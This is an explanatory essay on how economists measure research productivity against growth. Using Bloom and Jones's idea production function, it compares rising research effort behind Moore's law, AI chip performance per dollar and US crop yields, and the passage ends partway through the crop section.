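# Rising research inputs for constant growth: semiconductors, crops, medicine and AI compared

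## How research effort and growth are measured against each other

Economists who study innovation compare how fast a technology improves with how much research goes into improving it. In several old and successful technologies, the pace of improvement has held roughly steady for decades while research effort has multiplied. Artificial intelligence seems to follow the same pattern on a shorter timescale. Developers get each further gain in a model's abilities by multiplying the computing power and money they put into it. The philosopher Toby Ord has complained about this cost, and some critics take the rising inputs as a sign that progress is weak or nearly over. That inference depends on AI being unusual. If computer chips, corn and medicines needed similar increases and kept improving anyway, then rising inputs alone don't show that a technology is about to stall. The usual measure for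 comparing such different cases comes from growth economics.

### The accounting identity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from one line of arithmetic:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the effective number of researchers working on a technology. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number. If a thousand researchers keep a crop's yield rising at 2 percent a year, research productivity is 0.002 percent per researcher. If the same growth takes two thousand researchers a generation later, research productivity has halved.

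The identity always holds, because research productivity is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. Bloom and colleagues took the method from Robert Solow, who in 1957 divided economic growth into a part that labour and capital could explain and a part left over. Research productivity is also a leftover, so it includes everything other than research effort that affects progress. If a discovery in a distant branch of materials science helps chipmakers, the measured research productivity of chips rises. A falling figure therefore shows that growth has come to need more research, but not why.

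The best-known case studied by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) is the computer chip. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, they report that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

### Why an idea is a percentage

Nobody knows how to count ideas directly, so Bloom and colleagues follow a convention in growth theory and assume that each new idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage on average. A constant flow of ideas then produces constant exponential growth, and the growth rate can stand in for the number of ideas found. They note that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century are consistent with this, but they also call it a convenient definition and concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

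Because growth is measured in percentages, research productivity can fall even when researchers add the same amount each year. If a team of plant breeders adds one bushel per acre to a crop's yield every year, growth is 2 percent when the yield is 50 bushels and 1 percent when it reaches 100. The team's research productivity has then halved, although the breeders are doing exactly what they did before. A fall in research productivity means only that the same percentage gain takes more people, though "Ideas are getting harder to find" suggests a shortage of inspiration.

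### Turning money into researchers

Most records of research list spending, not people, and spending is a poor measure of effort over fifty years because wages rise as an economy grows richer. A laboratory with the same number of scientists doing the same work will therefore cost more each decade. Dividing growth by spending would show research productivity falling even if a fixed number of researchers could sustain growth forever.

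Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, for which they mostly use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A budget of $10 million at a skilled wage of $50,000 counts as 200 effective researchers. If the budget quadruples to $40 million while the wage doubles to $100,000, research effort only doubles, to 400 effective researchers.

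The result is a count of how many researchers the money could hire, so it includes spending on equipment and materials as well as salaries. It also partly adjusts for talent, because if a field hires its best people first, later recruits should earn less and so add less to the total.

Dividing research spending by the graduate wage is an imperfect correction. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less exceptional. The graduate wage would then understate how much the price of a given level of talent has risen, and the calculation would overstate the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the graduate wage and got similar results. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, cautions that when a field already spends heavily, doubling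 its budget may not double its real input, and that dividing by an average wage may miss the gap between the last researcher hired and the typical one.

### The idea production function

The identity describes what happened. To ask what steady growth requires, economists add an assumption about how research turns into progress, the idea production function:

dA/dt ÷ A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip or bushels per acre. For a whole economy it is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.
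- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises in a year, so dA/dt ÷ A is the growth rate.
- S is research effort.
- α is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) governs what happens when more people work at the same moment. With λ = 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth. With λ = 0.5 they produce only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is the diminishing-returns parameter. It governs how fast research productivity falls as the technology improves.

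λ and β are easy to confuse, since both can make research look less rewarding. A low λ means crowding among today's researchers. A high β means that yesterday's successes have made today's percentage gains harder, even for a researcher working alone.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results. They argue that the wage adjustment already accounts for any decline in researchers' average talent, that crowding should matter less when a field expands gradually, and that economists have not agreed on an alternative value. When they used λ = 0.75 instead, research productivity fell about three quarters as fast, but it still fell in nearly every case.

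The requirement for steady growth follows in a couple of steps. If the growth rate on the left side is constant, the right side must be constant too. As A rises, A^(−β) shrinks, so S^λ has to grow at exactly the pace that cancels the shrinkage. Write g_A for the growth rate of the technology and g_S for the growth rate of research effort. Then λ · g_S = β · g_A, and when λ = 1,

g_A = g_S ÷ β

The right side of the equation contains the *growth rate* of research effort, not its size. A technology with β = 2 can improve by 3 percent a year indefinitely if research effort grows by 6 percent a year. A research workforce that has stopped growing, however large, cannot sustain any constant percentage rate of improvement.

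The same equation can be rearranged to give the returns to research effort, r = λ ÷ β, which equals g_A ÷ g_S in steady growth. r is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, the total of all research done so far. Erdil and colleagues focus their survey on r because long-run behaviour in many growth models depends on this ratio and not on λ or β separately.

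The half-life of research productivity is the number of years that productivity takes to fall by half. When growth is steady, research effort has to double in the same time.

### A worked example

Suppose an imaginary technology doubles every ten years, a growth rate of about 7 percent a year, and employs 100 researchers at the start. If λ is 1, the number of researchers needed to maintain that growth rate depends on β as follows.

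| Year | Level of technology | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 141 | 200 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 8 | 100 | 283 | 800 | 6,400 |
| Half-life | | none | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| r | | unlimited | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each time the technology doubles, the research effort required for constant growth is multiplied by 2 to the power β. After thirty years, the same progress has required anywhere from the same number of researchers to 64 times as many.

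The β = 1 column is the plant breeders' case. Eight hundred researchers add eight times as much per year, in absolute terms, as the original hundred did, so the contribution per researcher is unchanged. With β = 0.5, each researcher adds more in absolute terms than a predecessor did, but research productivity still falls because the absolute gain needed for constant percentage growth rises faster. Absolute gains become harder only when β exceeds 1. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) makes the same distinction with an equivalent parameter, φ = 1 − β, which is negative when past discoveries make even unit improvements harder.

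Suppose that funding stops growing and the field stays at 100 researchers, with β = 1. In this model, the technology then improves by the same amount each year. It takes about 14 years to double instead of 10, and the next doubling takes another 29. By year 30 it has reached about 3 times its starting level instead of 8, and growth has slowed from 7 percent a year to a little over 2.

The half-life can be a misleading measure of how hard a field has become, because it depends on how fast the technology is improving as well as on β. Faster improvement uses up the easier gains sooner. Suppose a fast technology doubles every 2 years with β = 0.25, and a slow one doubles every 40 years with β = 2. Research productivity halves every 8 years in the fast technology and every 20 years in the slow one, so the fast one looks worse. But each doubling requires only 19 percent more researchers in the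 fast technology, compared with four times as many in the slow one. Bloom and colleagues found that chips are a real example of the fast kind. β or r is therefore the better guide for comparing technologies that improve at very different speeds.

### Constant research or growing research

β = 0 was the standard assumption in a large part of growth theory, though its column looks implausible beside the others. Paul Romer's 1990 model and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model both imply that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. The assumption is attractive for policy because it means a government can permanently raise the growth rate by permanently increasing the number of researchers, for example with a subsidy. Doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect.

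Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts Romer's model, because their research workforces had grown enormously and their growth rates had not. He proposed a modified version, called "semi-endogenous" because growth still comes from research but its long-run rate depends on factors usually treated as external, such as population growth. Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom reached similar models by other routes, and all three models have β above zero. Kortum treated research as a search in which a find counts only if it beats the best technique already known. In Segerstrom's model, each improvement in quality is harder to achieve than the one before.

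Population enters the models because the number of researchers cannot outgrow it forever. A country can move a larger share of its people into research, but the share can't pass 100 percent, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. In these models, a bigger research budget makes society permanently richer than it would have been, but the growth rate eventually returns to its earlier level. Jones (1998) reviews the rival theories in *Growth* and sorts them by whether a larger population raises the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

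Growth can take a very long time to return to its long-run rate. Jones calculates how long an economy takes to move halfway back to a long-run growth rate of 1 percent after something has raised growth to 2 percent. This takes about 14 years with β = 3 and about 200 years with β = 0.2. (Jones also calls this a half-life, but it differs from the half-life of research productivity.) Where β is low, a temporary surge in research could raise growth for longer than a human lifetime.

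Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity in percentage terms because they were testing the older models, which assume that research productivity measured this way is constant. That doesn't make percentage growth the right standard for every other question.

### Proportional, power-law and logarithmic returns

People who complain about diminishing returns often confuse three relations between input and output. In a proportional relation, ten times the input gives ten times the output. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another, usually smaller, factor. In a logarithmic relation, multiplying the input by some factor only adds a fixed amount to the output, so each equal step in output takes many times more input than the last.

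The choice of units can turn any of the three kinds of returns into another, so logarithmic returns are not necessarily the worst, although they sound much worse than the other two. Suppose a system's test score rises by one point for every tenfold increase in input. Its returns are logarithmic when measured in points, but two other people could describe the same system in different units and each find one of the other kinds.

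| Input | Score | 2 to the power of the score | 10 to the power of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Relation to input | logarithmic | power law | proportional |

The same technology can show power-law or logarithmic returns to research, depending on how its progress is measured. With λ = 1 and a long history of growth, the idea production function makes the level of a technology a power law of cumulative research effort, with exponent 1 ÷ β, so the two are proportional when β = 1. If progress is counted in doublings of the technology instead, the returns are logarithmic. For example, a chip with eight times as many transistors as another is three doublings ahead of it.

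Chess programs, for example, have Elo ratings, which are logarithmic because equal gaps in points represent equal ratios in the expected odds between two opponents. Erdil and colleagues convert the rating gains of Stockfish, an open-source program, into software efficiency, meaning how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. A steady rise in points can then appear as exponential growth in efficiency.

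A claim that a technology has logarithmic returns means little until the unit of output is named. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment from a Washington research centre, grants that progress is getting harder in the specification that Bloom and colleagues adopt, but asks why that specification should be the benchmark. The question is fair. Percentages are a natural measure for yields and transistor counts, since both have a true zero and doubling has a definite meaning. Other measures lack these properties. Bloom and colleagues do not report β for their medical cases, where output is years of life saved rather than an exponential growth rate, because the units would affect the answer.

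Erdil and colleagues suggest a practical test. A measure of output suits the idea production function if exponentially growing inputs should eventually make that measure grow exponentially. If a score rises by equal steps while inputs multiply, the score fails the test, but an exponential of the score may pass. The test identifies which version of the output fits the equation, but no transformation of the data can determine how much each step is worth to the people who use the technology.

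### Limits of the measurements

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. The result is exact only when both grow steadily. In the worked example, research effort stays at 100 people while the technology keeps improving, so the division gives an infinite r even though the true value is 1. Erdil and colleagues consider the method adequate for rough work but warn that in realistic cases its results can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more.

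Deciding whose research to count is harder still. For a chess program, one could count only the few people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count starts near zero and can grow far faster than the broad one, which makes returns to research look much lower. This can distort any comparison between AI and an industry with fifty years of accounts.

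The need to match research to the progress it produced also limits which technologies economists can study. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, for which the economist William Nordhaus had compiled good historical data. They dropped it because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they could not find a way to add up the research behind them. They kept the cases in which they felt most confident that the research they could count matched the progress they could measure.

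## Semiconductors: the research behind Moore's law

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that holds millions or billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. With more transistors, a chip can perform more operations at once. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. His observation became known as Moore's law, and its best-known version is that the number doubles about every two years. Nothing in physics guarantees this. Chipmakers treated the next doubling as a target and paid for the research they needed to reach it.

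Bloom and colleagues estimated that transistors per chip grew at a steady 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years.

### Counting transistors and researchers

A growth rate of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, means doubling every two years, or gaining about 41 percent from one year to the next. Bloom and colleagues support the figure with a Wikipedia chart of transistor counts, which follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale for more than forty years. They treat the rate as constant rather than estimating it separately for each decade.

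Research on Moore's law was harder to count because no agency keeps accounts for it. Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world. The list includes Intel, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, which were important in 1971 but few people remember now. They then converted each year's total into effective researchers.

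Many of these companies also did research unrelated to transistors. IBM and Toshiba, for example, made whole computers and many other products. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the share of each company's research that went into semiconductors. If a fifth of a company's recent American patents were in the semiconductor class, they counted a fifth of its research budget.

They counted semiconductor research in two ways. The broad count includes all research spending by specialist chip firms, but only a share of conglomerates' spending, equal to the share of their patents that are for semiconductors. The narrow count applies the patent share to every firm. Semiconductor patents fell from 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8 percent by 2010, so the narrow count leaves out most of Intel's later research spending. Some of the excluded research probably helped fit more transistors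 on a chip, though surely not all of it.

The table shows the results for each count. The last two columns come from dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by 35 percent, which gives β, the diminishing-returns parameter.

| Research included | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | Half-life of research productivity | β | Extra research for each doubling of transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
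| Baseline | 18-fold | 10.3 years | 0.19 | 14% |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 14.5 years | 0.14 | 10% |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 12.3 years | 0.16 | 12% |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 9.1 years | 0.22 | 16% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 5.1 years | 0.39 | 31% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 5.1 years | 0.39 | 31% |

The half-weight rows also give less weight to newer firms that specialise in memory chips or in chips for cars and televisions. Research effort rises more steeply in these rows, which means the firms given less weight did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014.

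Intel's 347-fold increase is a poor measure of how much research grew across the semiconductor industry. In 1971 Intel was a very young company and accounted for 0.4 percent of the semiconductor research in the data, so its research could grow far faster than the field's. Tracking only the eventual winner in any industry would give a similar result. The 8-fold to 26-fold range is the better guide to how much the industry as a whole had to increase its research.

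### Twenty-one doublings for four

At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, growing roughly 3 million-fold. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over 4 doublings, so the industry got about 5 doublings of transistors for each doubling of research effort.

If the growth is spread evenly over the period, each doubling of transistors needed about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If 1,000 researchers achieved the first doubling, the second needed about 1,140 and the third about 1,310. After ten years the industry needed nearly 2,000. After 21 such increases, it needed 18 times the original workforce.

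A researcher in 2014 contributed one eighteenth as much percentage growth as a researcher in 1971, but on a chip with 3 million times as many transistors. The later researcher therefore added about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year.

The idea production function gives a rough estimate of how chips would have improved if the industry had kept its research workforce at its 1971 size. With β at 0.19 and no allowance for researchers getting in one another's way, growth in transistors per chip would have slowed from 35 percent a year to half that after about 15 years, and to about 9 percent by 2014. The number of transistors would still have doubled about 10 times, a roughly 1,100-fold increase, reaching in 2014 the level that real chips reached around 1991. On this estimate, the growth in research effort accounts for the other 11 doublings that actually occurred.

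### Why β is low when productivity fell so fast

Research productivity in chips halved every ten years, faster than in the American economy as a whole. Yet Bloom and colleagues report a β of 0.2 for chips, compared with more than 3 for the whole economy. The chip figure is the lowest they find in any case where research productivity fell. (One of their counts for cotton gives a negative β because research productivity rose.)

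Research productivity halved in only ten years because chips improved so fast. They went through five doublings in that time, so the decline per doubling, which β measures, was small.

The annual fall in research productivity also depends on how fast research funding grows. Suppose research effort on chips had grown at 3.5 percent a year, about half the actual rate. With the same β, transistor counts would have grown at about 18 percent a year, and research productivity would have halved every 20 years instead of every 10. Judged by that half-life, the industry with less funding would look healthier than the real one, although it would have delivered far less progress.

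Bloom and colleagues think research grew so quickly because demand for chips did. Information technology is useful in almost every industry, so buyers kept finding uses for better chips, and the extra research was worth paying for even as each researcher's percentage contribution shrank. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, a note for the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, attributes a similar idea to Moore himself. On this reading, Moore's law was about supply and demand. Lower prices would create new demand, which could then pay for the next round of research.

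AI is now a large part of that demand. Based on Epoch AI's estimates from sales volumes and prices, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from just under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. A later update (Epoch AI, 2026) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Revenue from chip sales pays for the industry's research. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), demand from AI is driving new work on chip fabrication, memory and the links between chips. The industry once relied on the spread of computers into offices, homes and phones, but it now depends heavily on the spending plans of a few very large buyers.

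Demand explains why research effort rose, but not why β is small. Part of the reason may be that Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors on a chip. Transistors cover an area, so making each one about 30 percent narrower and shorter is enough to fit twice as many into the same space. If all the progress had come from shrinking, and they had measured the width of a transistor instead, they would have counted half as many doublings and found a β of about 0.4. That is still low, so the choice of unit explains some of the gap between chips and other technologies, but far from all of it.

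### How the estimate could be wrong

Discoveries from outside the chip industry raise its measured research productivity, so Bloom and colleagues don't think these discoveries undermine their finding of decline. That reasoning works if outside help stayed steady or increased. If chipmakers had much more free help in the 1970s than in 2014, the loss of that help would explain some of the measured decline. Bloom and colleagues don't test this possibility, and it is hard to see how company accounts could be used to test it.

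The accounts may also miss research from the early years, which would be a more serious problem. Small firms vanish from the records, so a dataset built around surviving companies would understate early research. Bloom and colleagues included firms such as Fairchild for this reason. If they still missed half of the research in 1971, the true rise in effort would be 9-fold, the half-life of research productivity would be nearly 14 years and β would be about 0.15. The decline in productivity would disappear only if they had missed about 94 percent of the early research.

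The assumption of constant growth is easier to challenge, since people were already arguing in 2014 about whether Moore's law had slowed. Bloom and colleagues remark that there always seems to be such a debate, and that any slowdown would strengthen their result. If growth had dropped to 17.5 percent a year by 2014, research productivity would have fallen 36-fold instead of 18-fold. A slowdown would also mean fewer doublings for the same increase in research, and so a higher β. Assuming constant growth may therefore understate both the decline in research productivity and the strength of diminishing returns.

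Bloom and colleagues write of chip "density", but their data are transistors per chip, which can also rise because chips get bigger. They mention computing per watt and the cost of information technology as alternatives, but choose the transistor count because it is the original and most famous version of the law. Kressel, in a contribution published by the OECD, argues that no single measure captures progress in computing, because a technology can run into diminishing returns along one line and then speed up when an unexpected innovation opens another. The choice of measure matters more for the years since 2014 than for the years Bloom and colleagues studied, when transistors were shrinking steadily and most of the measures improved together.

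### The price of factories and machines

The 18-fold figure covers research, not the cost of building chip factories. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the price of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years.

The physics of printing circuits is one reason for the expense. A factory makes chips on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon. Machines shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto the coated wafer. The light changes the coating, and solvents remove the parts of it that the light didn't reach. Repeating the process builds up a circuit layer by layer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be, so finer circuits have required shorter wavelengths. An article in the magazine Asterisk calls the cost of moving to them enormous. The newest such machine from the Dutch manufacturer ASML costs $380 million,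 according to Jacobs in *The microchip era may be ending*.

Research spending is difficult to separate from production spending for equipment such as ASML's machines. Bloom and colleagues included equipment makers because designing a machine is research. When a chipmaker buys the finished machine, its price becomes part of the cost of a factory. Adding factory spending to research spending would therefore count some of the design work twice.

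Designing a chip is expensive too. In Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?*, Suman Datta, an engineer at Georgia Tech, says chip companies have a very similar business model to drug companies that spend billions of dollars developing one drug. Companies in both industries spend most of the money before the first sale.

Large upfront costs favour large firms. If a factory costs $20 billion and stays at the leading edge for five years, it costs its owner $4 billion a year. A company that sells a million wafers a year has to recover $4,000 on each one. A company with the same factory and a quarter of the sales has to recover $16,000, and will struggle to match its rival's prices. If the next factory costs twice as much, the smaller company may reasonably decide not to build it. Dozens of companies once made their own chips, but by 2025 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing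 to make the most advanced processors.

Having fewer firms at the frontier could reduce duplicated research, or it could weaken the competitive pressure to do research. These two effects can't be separated in Bloom and colleagues' figures, which add up the whole industry's spending.

A rising factory price doesn't by itself show that progress is getting more expensive for buyers. If a factory costs twice as much but produces four times as many transistors, each transistor costs half as much to make. For most of the industry's history, transistor output grew faster than factory costs. Whether it still does depends on which version of Moore's law one has in mind.

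### Transistors on a chip

Moore's law has slowed by its most familiar measure, the number of transistors per chip. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, reports early results from a database of processors that he and colleagues at MIT have been building. He compares transistor counts in computers' central processors from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". His chart uses the average for each year's processors, which can fall behind that rate even while the best chip stays close to it. People who defend Moore's law often cite the best chip.

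The transistor counts of record chips have also become a less reliable guide to density. The machines that print circuits can't make a single chip larger than about 800 square millimetres, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, now joins separate pieces of silicon and sells them as one processor. Jacobs reports that Nvidia's largest has 208 billion transistors. Cerebras makes a single processor out of an entire wafer, with 4 trillion transistors, about 19 times as many as Nvidia's but packed no more tightly. Transistor counts per processor can keep rising in this way for some time, though a bigger piece of silicon costs more to make.

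Chipmakers are also stacking circuits. In *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*, Shivam describes TSMC's method of bonding whole wafers and Intel's method of stacking smaller pieces. Both shorten the distance data has to travel. When whole wafers are bonded, a defect in one layer can spoil the good circuit above it. Both methods also join layers that were made separately, which limits how many connections can run between them.

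The slowdown has physical causes. As transistors shrink, current leaks through them even when they are switched off, and heat becomes harder to remove. The *Asterisk* article, from about 2023, predicted that by around 2030 silicon transistors would reach their minimum size and the current way of printing circuits would reach its limit. In the *Live Science* article, however, Anton Persson and Tara Peña, who study materials only a few atoms thick, expect silicon transistors to keep shrinking over the next decade, but more slowly than before. They think that going much smaller may eventually require other materials.

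The ultimate limits are much further away. *MIT Technology Review* surveyed them in October 2026. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America, reports that energy use is closest to its limit, but that today's chips still use up to a million times the theoretical minimum. These limits leave plenty of room for better computers, but they don't show how to build them or what the research would cost.

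### The cost of a transistor

Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest price per transistor. By this stricter standard, Moore's law may have stopped more than ten years ago. The *Asterisk* article cites estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, returning by about 2023 to its level from around 2005.

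Hutcheson reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 after, by his own account, championing Moore's law for more than 40 years. He argues that the cost of a given area of wafer is now rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it, because manufacturing keeps getting more complicated. If a new generation fits 50 percent more transistors into each square millimetre but each square millimetre costs 60 percent more, the cost per transistor rises about 7 percent.

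Both estimates come from firms that sell analysis to the industry, and outsiders can't easily check them, but they agree on the direction. They also help explain why the slowdown seems much worse to some people than to others. Buyers who want the best chip at any price still get more transistors with each generation, while companies that make cheap chips for washing machines have little reason to move to the newest process.

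### Performance per dollar

Most buyers of AI chips care about calculations, not transistor counts, and the number of calculations a dollar buys is still growing quickly.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on 102 Nvidia processors from 2007 to 2025. These chips, called GPUs, began as graphics hardware and now do most of the world's AI computing. Their peak speed in calculations with 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. Launch prices rose 14.8 percent a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly, at 40.8 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, it doubles about every two years, almost exactly the traditional pace of Moore's law.

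Epoch AI gets a similar result by another method. It divides the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, so popular chips count for more than rare ones. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. It rose at only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years with one big change of generation are a weak basis for a trend, but Epoch AI also makes a longer comparison. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which also comes to about 49 percent a year over nine years.

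Calculations can get cheaper even if transistors don't, mostly because designers have made the same transistors do more of one kind of work. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores, built for the matrix multiplication that dominates AI. An ordinary core on an Nvidia chip does one multiply-and-add step per clock cycle, while each of the first Tensor Cores did 64. Nvidia had earlier added hardware for 16-bit numbers, which take up less space on a chip and half as much memory as 32-bit ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit these two changes with raising 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

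Designers can't repeat such changes forever, because a number has only so many bits to remove. Del Sozzo and colleagues call specialisation a workable route to further gains "at least temporarily". They leave out the formats smaller than 16 bits that Nvidia has since introduced, and point out that mixing formats in an estimate makes progress look nearly twice as fast.

Specialisation also means that users with other needs gain less. Many scientific simulations require 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's best chips has fallen since 2022 as the company has given more of the chip to AI. Memory also limits these gains, because the speed at which a chip can fetch data, measured per dollar, has grown by only 7.8 percent a year, doubling about every nine years. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data gains little from faster arithmetic, so peak speeds overstate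 the progress that users see.

Prices also include profit, and Nvidia's margins are high. Epoch AI notes that Google's own chips look like better value partly because Google pays close to what they cost to make. If Nvidia's margins fell, performance per dollar could jump without any new research.

We can't simply use the figures for AI chips to extend Bloom and colleagues' calculation for 1971 to 2014. Performance per dollar reflects work on chip design, memory and software as well as on smaller transistors, so a fair estimate of β would have to count the research in all these fields. Performance per dollar has kept close to the old pace of Moore's law, but we can't infer from this whether each doubling still requires only 14 percent more research than the last.

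## Crop yields: corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat

The yields of America's main crops, or the harvest per acre, have grown by about 1.5 percent a year since 1960. At that rate they double every 46 years, whereas transistor counts doubled every two. Bloom and colleagues studied corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, partly because the United States has unusually good records of both harvests and agricultural research. When they counted only research on seeds, research productivity in the four crops fell by about 6 percent a year on average, nearly as fast as in chips.

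### Measuring harvests and research

Output for these crops is the average yield on real farms, as recorded by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Yields vary with the weather, and a bad year lowers them much more than a good year raises them. Bloom and colleagues therefore smoothed each series, then took average growth over the following five years as their measure of progress.

Both measures of research effort count public and private spending in the United States, and exclude research on machinery, farm management and what happens after the harvest. The narrow measure covers only seed research, meaning cross-breeding and genetic modification, including traits that help a plant resist insects or survive herbicides. The broader measure adds research on crop protection, such as the development of herbicides and pesticides.

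The table shows how each quantity changed between 1969 and 2009, with × for a rise and ÷ for a fall. The changes in yield growth come from comparing the other two columns.

| Crop | Research included | Research effort | Yield growth | Research productivity | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Seeds only | × 23.0 | ÷ 2.3 | ÷ 52.2 | 7 years |
| Corn | Seeds and crop protection | × 5.3 | ÷ 2.3 | ÷ 12.0 | 11 years |
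| Soybeans | Seeds only | × 23.4 | × 1.3 | ÷ 18.7 | 9 years |
| Soybeans | Seeds and crop protection | × 7.3 | × 1.3 | ÷ 5.8 | 16 years |
| Cotton | Seeds only | × 10.6 | × 2.8 | ÷ 3.8 | 20 years |
| Cotton | Seeds and crop protection | × 1.7 | × 2.8 | × 1.7 | none |
| Wheat | Seeds only | × 6.1 | ÷ 1.9 | ÷ 11.7 | 11 years |
| Wheat | Seeds and crop protection | × 2.0 | ÷ 1.9 | ÷ 3.8 | 21 years |

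Corn is the most extreme case. Seed research rose 23-fold while yield growth fell by more than half, so research productivity fell 52-fold. If crop protection research is also counted, research rose about 5-fold and productivity fell 12-fold. Yield growth is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from which research is counted.

The narrow count rises so steeply partly because it starts from a small base. If all corn research rose 5.3-fold while seed research rose 23-fold, seeds can't have been more than 23 percent of the total in 1969. Some research probably also moved into seeds from other areas, such as insecticides. Clancy, in *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?*, an essay published by the OECD, mentions corn with a gene that protects it from rootworms, so that farmers need less insecticide. If a company stops trying to develop a better insecticide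 and looks for such a gene instead, the narrow count treats its work as new research, even though the company is still fighting the same insect. The broader count therefore seems the safer guide, and it still shows research productivity falling in three of the four crops.

Cotton is the exception. On the broader count, cotton research rose only 1.7-fold while yield growth nearly tripled, so research productivity rose by about two thirds. On the narrow count, research productivity fell almost 4-fold. The result also depends heavily on growth at the start and end of the period. If cotton did badly around 1969 for reasons unrelated to research, its later growth would look more impressive than it was.

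Yield is also a rough measure of what research achieves. By 2014, nearly 90 percent of American corn carried a gene for resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate, which makes weeds cheaper to control but affects yields only indirectly. Clancy cites an estimate that farmers will pay an extra $5 to $17 an acre for one such trait. Fertiliser raises yields without any new seed, and American farms more than tripled their use of it between 1948 and 2017. If fertiliser contributed more to yield growth in the early years than later on, Bloom and colleagues' figures overstate how productive early seed research was and how much that productivity has since fallen.

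Total factor productivity, which accounts for fertiliser, labour and other inputs, has also slowed. Clancy compares estimates from USDA and from a group of academic economists. The two series disagree about the 1980s, but in both, the productivity gain of American farms over 20 years falls from 40 to 50 percent at the start to 20 to 30 percent at the end.

### Yields that rise in a straight line

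Corn yields have risen by about the same number of bushels each year. Clancy estimates that they rose about 38.5 bushels per acre every 20 years between 1970 and 2021, or 1.9 bushels a year. That is annual growth of 2.6 percent at 75 bushels per acre and 1.3 percent at 150. Extending Clancy's trend back from recent harvests gives roughly those yields for 1969 and 2009.

If corn yields had risen by the same number of bushels per acre each year, their percentage growth rate would have halved over the period. The measured rate fell by a factor of 2.3, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from expressing growth as a percentage.

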